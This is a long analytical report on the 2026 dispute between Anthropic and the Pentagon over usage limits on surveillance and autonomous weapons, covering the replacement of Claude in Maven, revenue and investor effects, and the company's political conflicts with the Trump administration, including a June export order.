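
OpenAI kept much of Anthropic's position on surveillance and gave up more on weapons. It relies on technical control that the public cannot see, so its limits depend on its willingness to use that control against a large customer. Google's terms still cover both subjects, but Google seems to have given up the power to enforce the restrictions. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that xAI would offer the government whatever it wanted, but he runs a competitor, and nothing published shows whether he was right.

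Before any of these classified deals, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work, according to the February report by Axios. OpenAI says it will not remove "key technical safeguards", though it decides which safeguards are key. Its statement can be consistent with the Axios report, because a military customer may not need the filter that stops a member of the public from asking about explosives.

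A company can also limit its military work by choosing its projects. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. The Pentagon signed a classified deal with Google two months later, so the withdrawal evidently did little damage to the relationship. A customer can tolerate a company leaving a competition more easily than it can tolerate the company restricting a product the customer already depends on, and Google did not ask the Pentagon to accept a general rule. However, outsiders cannot hold Google to a limit it applies case by case.

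Congress cannot easily compare the deals either. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the phrase about lawful use, despite earlier requests from Congress. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. She is a long-standing critic of the administration, but the answers to her questions would show whether the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves or to the company asking for them.

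### Replacing Claude in Maven

Removing Claude from Maven was the hardest part of the switch. Maven combines intelligence from many sensors into a single picture for troops, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude had been part of it since 2024. Futurism's *Killer Claude* reports that, according to Washington Post sources, Maven produced precise coordinates for missile strikes in the Iran war and ranked the targets by importance. Pentagon officials described Claude's work more mildly, saying it summarised long documents and helped organise logistics (TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). Both accounts may be accurate, because the first describes the whole Maven system and the second only the language model inside it.

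Replacing a model is hard because people build a lot around it. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of the software, a source told Air Force Times in March. Pentagon developers stood to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Excel. Others delayed the switch because they expected Anthropic and the Pentagon to settle.

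The military also has to certify new software before using it on its networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in the same article that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

The switch was faster than that. The Marine Corps said on March 20 that it would not use Claude in Maven (Janes, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In May the Pentagon was still asking expert users in five regional commands to test OpenAI's and Google's models on a platform separate from Maven (The Star, *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 2026). By mid-June Grok was in use inside Maven. On September 10 Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved overall (Vincent).

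Saunders may have overestimated the time, or the Pentagon may have hurried the certification. Adding a new model to an already approved platform may also have been easier than certifying a whole new system. The Pentagon has not published what the work cost, and Palantir and other contractors may have paid for some of it.

Maven kept growing during the change. By September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

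The evidence about the Pentagon's use of Grok comes from a lawsuit over gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centers. The NAACP, a civil rights group, had sued xAI, and the government intervened on xAI's side. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, swore in a supporting statement that Grok was in use in Maven, and that Maven had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*). Some headlines credited Grok with those strikes.

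Stanley attributed the strikes to Maven's workflows rather than to Grok specifically, and he gave no dates for Grok's use, as the news site Spill noted. In mid-March the Pentagon had not yet begun to move its Iran operations off Claude. If the 96 hours fell in the first weeks of the war, Claude probably did much of the work that the headlines credited to Grok. The government also had a reason to stress how much the military needed xAI, since it was trying to keep the turbines running.

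### Were the substitutes as good?

In February, rivals' models were probably not as good as Claude for specialised government work. A defense official conceded to Axios that rival companies "are just behind" in this area. The Pentagon was threatening Anthropic at the time, so the official had little reason to overstate Claude's lead, and the remark deserves some weight. Sources also doubted that Grok would be an equivalent replacement for Claude (ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). In March, one IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

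By September Michael was saying the opposite. He told reporters that Maven users who had tried newer versions of ChatGPT liked it "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael had led the case against Anthropic, so he is a poor judge of how well the replacement went. He was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the Claude that users remembered, which was probably an old version by then. That comparison is fair for deciding what the military should use today, but it does not show that the Pentagon would be worse off with a current Claude.

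In apparent contrast, another official at the same conference, who pays for Claude at home, said it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so Claude might have been just as slow there.

The Pentagon has published no results from its own tests, so it is unclear how the rivals' models compare with Anthropic's in quality. The gap that officials described in February had probably become small by the autumn, because all the leading developers release new models every few months. Michael made this argument in May, when he predicted that rivals would soon match Anthropic's Mythos model.

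The delay on GenAI.mil is easier to measure. OpenAI began preparing a version of ChatGPT for the platform in February and expected to launch it in early July, but troops didn't get it until August 31 (Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026)). Grok arrived the same day. For almost nine months, Gemini was the only one of the four promised models on the platform. The dispute does not explain why ChatGPT was late, and nobody knows whether Claude would have arrived sooner. Even so, the platform had more than 1.3 million users after five months.

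### Did the refusal prevent anything?

The military kept using Claude until the replacements were ready, so it never had to stop work for lack of a model. The two restrictions did not apply to most of what Claude did in the Iran war.

If the Pentagon had no interest in the two forbidden uses, as it said, Anthropic's refusal prevented nothing, at least under the current leadership. If the Pentagon did want them, the refusal removed one possible tool and left several others. Under the reported terms, Google could object to a use the government considered lawful but could not veto it.

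A language model developer has limited power to prevent autonomous weapons, since weapons such as the Harpy drone work without a language model. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any of the new suppliers' models to run a fully autonomous weapon, but outsiders would know little about it if it had, since Warren's requests for details have gone unanswered.

Surveillance is different because language models are good at combining huge numbers of records. Anthropic's refusal probably had an indirect effect here. It drew attention to purchased data, and criticism of OpenAI's first contract led to a written ban on using such data to monitor Americans. Without the dispute, OpenAI might never have asked for that clause. But the clause binds the Pentagon only when it uses OpenAI's system, and the Pentagon can choose another model for a task that OpenAI forbids.

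Anthropic's refusal also gave the Pentagon a reason to depend less on any one company. In September Michael said relying on a single model had been a "mistake", whatever the merits of the dispute. The next lab to refuse will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had in February, because it will be one of several suppliers on the classified networks and the Pentagon already has practice replacing a supplier.

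## Did customers, investors and staff punish or reward the refusal?

Some customers left Anthropic or cut their spending after the government acted against it, but investors kept investing. In March 2026 the company's executives told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars that year. Revenue then grew so quickly that the company could have lost a billion dollars in sales without it showing in the accounts. The refusal also brought Claude a burst of public support, but this probably earned the company little money.

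### What Anthropic's executives predicted

Three executives gave sworn statements supporting the lawsuit Anthropic filed on March 9. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated the damage under two readings of the government's action. On the narrow reading, customers had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk. On the broad reading, any business with Anthropic could endanger a company's federal contracts. Rao thought defense contractors were the most likely to take that view, and that Anthropic could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from them.

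He then adjusted for how likely each kind of customer was to read the ban broadly, and put the possible loss across the whole business at "multiple billions of dollars". The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces his reasoning. The larger figure depended on how frightened he expected customers to be, so it would fall if judges or officials clarified the ban's limits.

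Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, gave more specific numbers, which The Standard listed. He expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue (yearly income from continuing contracts) from existing and expected Pentagon work. The Pentagon's award to Anthropic averaged at most $100 million a year, so he was evidently also counting other deals, including some the company only hoped to sign. Annualized sales to governments had quadrupled between December and January, and Anthropic had expected them to pass $500 million in 2026 and reach several billion dollars within five years.

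Rao also worried about raising money. Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from investors and earned a little over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling AI. He described a spiral in which investors avoid a company that is losing customers, and customers avoid a company that is struggling to raise money. A major investor had told him that the Pentagon was contacting companies in its portfolio about their use of Claude. That account is second-hand but, if accurate, means officials were pressing Anthropic's customers directly as well as posting about the company online.

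Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) predicted that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This is much higher than Rao's estimate, though it covers a longer period and includes sales through other companies.

Anthropic had already reassured customers without Pentagon work, and on March 5 Amodei repeated that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of customers. The executives' forecasts four days later do not quite contradict this, because fear of the designation spread well beyond the customers it covered. Still, Anthropic stressed the designation's limited legal scope when reassuring customers and the wider fear when asking a judge for help.

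### The customers who cut back

The specific deals are better evidence than the forecasts, because the government's lawyers could have asked for proof of them. Most are described in the statement of Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that the company's lawyer, Michael Mongan, added the example of the pharmaceutical company at a hearing on March 10.

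| Customer | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A partner with a project for the Food and Drug Administration | Switched from Claude to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected sales |
| Financial institutions | Negotiations stalled | About $180 million combined |
| An unnamed customer | Paused a contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company | Halved its contract | From $10 million to $5 million |
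| A pharmaceutical company | Asked to shorten its contract by ten months | Not given |

Mongan also mentioned a financial services company that had paused talks over a $50 million contract, which may be part of the $180 million. If every stalled or paused deal collapsed, the known losses would total about $300 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because companies that paused talks in early March may have signed later. Judge Lin later found that the blacklisting had led to three cancellations.

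The financial technology company is the clearest case, because it told Anthropic that the Pentagon dispute was its reason. That explanation is not conclusive, because a customer that wants to spend less on software has a strong incentive to blame the news, and Anthropic stood to benefit from repeating the explanation to a judge.

More than 100 business customers also contacted the company to express what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt". These inquiries came during the ten days when Hegseth's post was the main official account of what contractors could do. It is not clear how many of these customers later left. Some presumably stayed once the government's lawyers accepted, on March 19, that contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

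The lost Food and Drug Administration project is different because it had nothing to do with defense. Trump's order had covered civilian agencies, so a partner selling to one of them had a good reason to change models. Lin's injunction removed that reason a few weeks later, but a partner that has already rebuilt its product around another model has little reason to pay to rebuild it again.

### Companies that had built on Claude

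The designation also created a risk for companies that had built Claude into their products. Figma, which makes design software, told investors on May 14 that the designation might harm its ability to sell to the government. It had built AI features on Claude for products that federal agencies buy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Figma gave this warning seven weeks after the injunction, so the court's temporary order had not removed its concern about government sales.

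Four trade associations described similar trouble to the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April. They reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members would need to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. Under the procurement rules, a Section 4713 designation applies to anything a contractor uses to perform an affected contract, which could include tools its engineers use internally.

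Microsoft told Lin in March that removing Anthropic's software would be expensive for government suppliers and that some might find no alternative. Microsoft owns stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its interests were mixed. The warning about alternatives now looks too strong, because the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months.

The companies that had relied most on Claude faced the largest bills, which gives other buyers a reason to keep their products easy to move to another model. This could hurt Anthropic in ordinary commercial markets. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says one of the company's main tasks is to become so deeply integrated into its customers' operations that switching would be almost impossible. A buyer that has read Figma's warning will probably try to avoid such dependence, at least for anything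 it sells to the government.

### What happened to revenue

Annualized revenue, or run rate, projects sales from a recent short period over a full year. It shows where a fast-growing company is heading, but the company has not yet earned the money. The last revenue figure in this table is actual quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
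| Start of January | $9 billion | — |
| February | About $14 billion | About $380 billion |
| March 3 | More than $19 billion | — |
| Late May | About $47 billion | $965 billion |
| July to September | About $68 billion | — |
| November 18 | — | $1.5 trillion |

The figures up to March come from people familiar with the company, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Particle News reported the rise to $47 billion. The later results come from a securities filing, reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion in the same period of 2025.

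The Pentagon contract was tiny relative to Anthropic's revenue. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.95 billion, and the contract's $200 million ceiling was about 1.2% of that. Spread evenly over two years, the contract would have brought in at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of third-quarter revenue.

The half a billion dollars that Ramasamy had expected from all public-sector customers in 2026 was also small, at about 1% of the company's annualized revenue in late May. It would have been closer to 3% when he made his statement in March, and the executives could not have known then how quickly the rest of the business would grow.

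### Why the growth does not show that the refusal was free

Anthropic was already growing very fast before Trump's order of February 27. Its annualized revenue more than doubled in the nine weeks up to March 3, growing by nearly 9% a week. From then until late May, it grew by between 7 and 8% a week. If the earlier pace had continued, annualized revenue in late May would have been a little over $50 billion instead of $47 billion.

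The gap could be damage from the dispute, but it could just as easily be ordinary slowing, since very fast growth rarely lasts. The underlying figures are also rounded. Still, growth was no faster after the dispute than before it, which rules out the popular story that the refusal sped up Anthropic's growth.

A loss of $1 billion in revenue would also have been easy to miss, because revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters, or roughly 1% a day. If nervous customers had delayed all of the company's growth by ten days, second-quarter revenue would have been about $1 billion lower but still far above the first quarter's.

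The growth has several causes that have little to do with the Pentagon. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Most of its third-quarter revenue came from customers paying for tokens, the small units of data a model processes. Programming tools use huge numbers of tokens, and Claude was popular with programmers well before the dispute. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, which would have brought in customers regardless of what Hegseth did.

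The worst of the punishment did not last long, either. Rao's figure of "multiple billions" depended on customers believing that any dealings with Anthropic were dangerous. Government lawyers dropped that reading within three weeks, and Lin's injunction followed a week later. The broad ban Hegseth announced would also have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, two of the suppliers from which it secured large amounts of new computing capacity that spring. Anthropic's growth therefore shows how it coped with a fairly narrow exclusion, but is poor evidence of how it would have fared under the broad ban.

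The shortage of computing power may also have hidden some losses. Rolfes points out that Anthropic cannot sell more than it has the capacity to run, so other customers may have used the capacity freed by any who left that spring.

Growth did slow later in the year. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, calculated implied monthly sales and concluded that they barely rose between July and September. Rolfes said that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times July's annualized revenue, which implies sales of about $5.4 billion that month. The rest of the quarter's total averages about $5.8 billion a month for August and September, which fits Blodget's conclusion.

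There is little reason to blame the refusal for that slowdown. Anthropic attributed part of it to lower prices, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that price cuts by competitors may have caused this. The D.C. Circuit did not rule against the company until September 25, five days before the quarter ended. The Commerce Department's June export restrictions, which made Anthropic temporarily switch off its two newest models, are a more plausible government cause, but they were a separate action.

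The best estimate of the loss for 2026 is probably Rao's lower one, hundreds of millions of dollars. He assumed that customers could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it for everything else, which is close to the rule in force since late March. He had an incentive to estimate high, but some of the commercial deals in the court papers would add to his figure. Even $500 million would be about 1.5% of the $33 billion or so that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year. A loss in the low billions is possible, and so is a small net gain from the publicity.

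### Investors kept buying

In February, before the dispute peaked, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion. On March 5, the column *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm* (2026) suggested that the dispute could complicate a stock market listing and large business deals. In late May, the company raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fiegerman, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, 2026). This was the first time investors had valued Anthropic above OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

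Rao's spiral did not begin. Within about three months, investors more than doubled the price they would pay, even as the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems and the Section 4713 designation was in force.

Anthropic's public offering also went well. On November 18 it sold 980 million shares, up from a planned 825 million, at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The D.C. Circuit had upheld the company's exclusion from Pentagon work less than two months earlier, so buyers knew about the ruling.

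Not everyone wanted the shares. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the price "too rich" because he had doubts about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position in it. Before the listing, Rolfes was asked about the company's economic and regulatory hurdles. He said he did not see regulation as one, and named computing power and energy as the biggest. Neither mentioned the Pentagon in those answers.

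Investors may have taken the risk of government action into account and still found the shares attractive, so the successful sale does not show that they ignored it. In June, Fortune (2026) asked whether a valuation near $1 trillion fully reflected the danger that officials could switch off the company's main product overnight. If that danger lowered a $1.5 trillion valuation by only 1%, the discount would be $15 billion, or 75 times the ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The largest cost of the refusal could therefore be a slightly lower share price, which no one can measure.

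The press had also reported a $2 trillion target before the listing. Political risk might explain the lower final figure, but growth had slowed and technology shares had been volatile in the preceding weeks, and either would be enough on its own.

Investors who dislike Anthropic's restrictions have little power to change them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust elects a majority of the board, and a company of the seven co-founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A fund manager who thinks the company should sign an "any lawful use" contract can sell the shares or decline to buy them, but can't outvote the founders. A safety-focused lab with an ordinary ownership structure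 might face more pressure to give in, particularly in a year when revenue was not growing tenfold.

### Support from the public and from AI researchers

Claude rose to first place in Apple's US chart of free apps in the days after Trump's order, the clearest sign that ordinary users approved. Chart position reflects recent downloads, so a few days of publicity can take an app to the top. It does not measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

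Consumer subscriptions cannot explain much of Anthropic's growth, because most of its revenue comes from token use. If the publicity had brought in a million new subscribers who each paid $20 a month for a year, they would have added $240 million in revenue. That is more than the Pentagon contract's two-year ceiling, but only about 0.4% of the company's annualized revenue in the third quarter. The published totals are therefore too coarse to show whether new subscriptions made up for the lost contract.

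People who downloaded Claude and never paid used computing power that Anthropic was short of that spring. They may still have been worth having if they later recommended Claude at work, but any resulting sales would take months to appear and would be almost impossible to separate from the effect of better models.

AI researchers publicly backed Anthropic. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter in February. In March, dozens of scientists and researchers from the two companies wrote jointly to Lin. They argued that current AI could not "safely or reliably" handle fully autonomous lethal targeting, and that no one should use it for mass surveillance of Americans. Their support carries some weight because they understand the technology and work for Anthropic's competitors. But Google still signed its own classified agreement with the Pentagon the following month.

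Signing a letter is also much easier than leaving a job, so the letters are weak evidence that the refusal helped Anthropic recruit. Hiring and retention figures would be hard to interpret too, because Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November. That gave employees who held shares a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the Pentagon, and it could also have attracted researchers at other labs who admired the refusal.

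The refusal may even hurt Anthropic with staff. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists employees among the people whose opinion of it could suffer from the government's actions. It also warns that it might face worse treatment in visa decisions for its staff, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. AI labs recruit from all over the world, so unfavorable visa decisions could hurt one more than losing a contract would. Stanciuc does not report any such decisions.

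### What lasted into the autumn

The panic of early March was brief, but in October Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that the Pentagon dispute could still do "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

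Anthropic also warned, without giving an amount, that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, as quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such language is partly routine. Companies regularly tell investors that policy changes could affect them, especially if they sell to governments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so its lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

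The word "may" is slightly more informative, because a company can also face shareholder lawsuits if it describes a loss as only possible when it has already happened. Anthropic's wording therefore suggests that by October it had not identified a loss it considered material. A few hundred million dollars over a year might not be material to a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, so this fits the lower of Rao's two estimates.

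Customers' demands for protection in their contracts could matter more than the cancellations did. A bank might ask for the right to leave without penalty if the government restricts Claude, or for Anthropic to pay for the move to another model. The pharmaceutical company that asked for a shorter contract in March wanted similar protection. Such terms barely reduce revenue while relations with Washington are calm. If the government acted again, many customers could leave at once, and Anthropic would lose far more than it did in March.

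The most lasting loss is probably the several billion dollars of public-sector business that Anthropic had projected within five years. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, but the Pentagon cannot while its exclusion stands, and Pentagon staff are getting used to other models. If Anthropic eventually misses out on $3 billion a year, that would be less than 5% of its annualized revenue today. The loss would matter more if commercial growth kept slowing, because government agencies often stay with a software supplier for many years.

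## Did the refusal cost Anthropic political influence?

The refusal damaged Anthropic's standing with the Trump administration, but officials had already been complaining about the company since at least May 2025, mostly over its lobbying and hiring. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export order that led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for nearly three weeks, but no public evidence ties that order to the Pentagon dispute. Several agencies kept working with the company throughout, largely because they wanted its models.

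### The quarrels of 2025

Most technology executives tried to get on good terms with Trump when he returned to office. Amodei had urged associates to vote for Kamala Harris in 2024 and described Trump as a "feudal warlord", and in January 2025 he opposed the repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. By May, officials working on AI policy saw Anthropic as an obstacle, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025).

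| Subject | What Anthropic or its people did | What the administration wanted or disliked |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Lobbied Congress against a ten-year ban on them | Wanted the ban, so that state laws would not slow the industry down |
| Chips for the Gulf | Its adviser Ben Buchanan opposed a deal with Gulf states | Wanted to sell the chips, to draw the region away from China |
| Staff | Hired former Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra | Complained about the hires at a White House meeting |
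| Jobs | Amodei predicted that AI would wipe out half of entry-level office jobs within five years | Found the prediction annoying |

None of these quarrels concerned what customers may do with Claude.

The ban on state laws was part of Trump's main budget bill. Amodei later said that Anthropic objected because the ban would have blocked state laws without setting a federal standard. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, so Anthropic's lobbying is very unlikely to have decided the outcome. Albergotti had predicted in May that the lobbying would make little difference. Anthropic therefore angered the White House by opposing a measure that would probably have failed anyway.

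The argument about chips was partly about undoing Biden's policies. Buchanan had helped design Biden's limits on chip exports to the Gulf, and Trump replaced them with a deal that let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that data centers abroad could become like factories that can make "both cars and tanks". Anthropic, like some Republican senators, also wanted to keep American chips out of China. Such limits would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its position on China served its commercial interests as well as its stated concern about security.

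### David Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the complaints public in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was suggesting that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules written that would help it and burden others. He also accused it, in a post, of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states. 404 Media connected the post to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols.

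SB 53 does not fit the charge very well. It exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic proposed an early version of that exemption. The law spared almost every start-up but applied to Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $7 billion at the time.

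A milder version of the charge is more plausible. A large company that already publishes its safety protocols, as Anthropic did, can comply cheaply with a law that makes its rivals publish theirs. Lansing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill, before endorsing the weaker SB 53. Anthropic seems to have chosen the regulation it could accept, which is common and doesn't mean it is lying about the dangers. According to Nolan, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%, and he may well believe that while also benefiting from rules based on it.

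Amodei's reply to Sacks was conciliatory. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, praised Trump's AI plan and said the company had hired people from both parties. But he kept all the positions that had annoyed the White House.

Some people who were not allied with Trump also thought that Anthropic was trying to do too much. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht argued that a leading lab could no longer be a neutral authority, a policy advocate and a political renegade all at once. He wrote after several episodes in late 2025 had led people to accuse the company of pursuing an agenda. Governments listen to a safety-focused lab partly because it understands the technology, but officials give its warnings less weight once they see it as a political opponent.

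### How the usage policy made relations worse

Anthropic's usage policy became a grievance for the administration in September 2025, when the company turned down surveillance work from contractors serving federal police agencies. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that, according to two senior officials, the refusal deepened the administration's existing hostility to the company. One of them said Anthropic was in effect making a moral judgment about how police agencies do their jobs.

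Albergotti also wrote that the White House had promoted American AI companies as patriotic champions and expected loyalty in return. Officials who think this way may see a contract restriction as a political act, particularly when it comes from a company that has just lobbied against their bill. That view would explain why they suspected Anthropic of enforcing its policy selectively, even though the rules were older than the administration.

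However, the earlier quarrels had not stopped the government from buying Claude. The Pentagon and GSA made deals with Anthropic in the summer of 2025, after the arguments over state laws, chip sales to the Gulf and Biden's former staff. Agencies that wanted Claude seem to have ignored the White House's irritation until Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

### The export order of June 2026

On June 5, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security 'risk'* that Anthropic's relations with the White House were improving, although its dispute with the Pentagon continued. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

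US export rules can treat access by a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, according to Fortune (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls of its kind.

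Officials gave overlapping reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after he refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another concern, that China might have gained access to Mythos.

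The warning about the jailbreak appears to have come from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Some analysts questioned Amazon's motives because it also sells rival models, but trying to hurt Anthropic would be odd when Amazon's investment in it is worth billions of dollars.

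Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and warned that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

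According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), dozens of security executives supported Anthropic on the technical point in an open letter, calling the capability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. If they were right, the order was an overreaction, but officials may have been overreacting to a warning rather than seeking revenge.

### Did the Pentagon dispute cause the export order?

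No public evidence shows that it did. A different department issued the order, on different grounds, after a warning from a private company. Sacks denied any connection, though he had clashed with Anthropic many times and probably would not have admitted one.

The two disputes also involved opposite complaints. Hegseth thought Anthropic restricted its models too much, while Commerce acted because officials thought people could get around the restrictions too easily. Commerce could have issued the same order to a lab that had accepted "any lawful use."

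Hegseth publicly linked the two. Two days after the order, he boasted in a post that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and said that every day proved him right. The post shows that he enjoyed the company's trouble, but it isn't evidence that he helped cause it.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Washington was worried about powerful models generally. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order. This could be a sign that Anthropic was treated worse, but Fable was already on general sale, and Sacks says the administration asked Amodei first.

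The dispute may still have had an indirect effect. After four months of lawsuits and insults, officials may have been less willing to believe Anthropic when it said the jailbreak was minor. This would be hard to prove even with access to the government's emails, because Sacks and others had distrusted the company's statements about risk since 2025.

The Commerce Department relented fairly quickly. On June 26, it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

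The order was politically awkward for Anthropic. The company had long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and it repeated this while complaining that officials had blocked one of its own. Its position was consistent, because it wanted a transparent process set out in law and this order came with few details. But it had helped make the case for a power that the administration then used against it.

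### The autumn campaign and the prospectus

Trump's allies attacked Amodei again in September, before the midterm elections. In a memo that circulated in the White House, a Trump political adviser linked him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with philanthropy. The adviser wrote that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", as Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Amodei says he is not a member. Stanciuc reports that Trump himself mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

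The passages that Curi and Caputo quote are about philanthropy, animals and machine minds, and don't mention surveillance or weapons. Their sources said Trump's supporters saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for slower AI development, but Trump's circle regarded Amodei as the main voice of AI safety after his "major fallouts" with the administration that year. The refusal therefore probably made him a bigger target, even though his opponents attacked him for other things.

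Amodei also had trouble seeing the president. Months before the memo, Anthropic staff asked about a meeting, and White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird", a senior official told Curi and Caputo. Amodei said he and Trump had a good conversation at an energy summit in Pennsylvania in 2025. Anthropic lost some influence if its chief executive could not get a meeting with the president, but the official attributed the advice to Amodei's personality.

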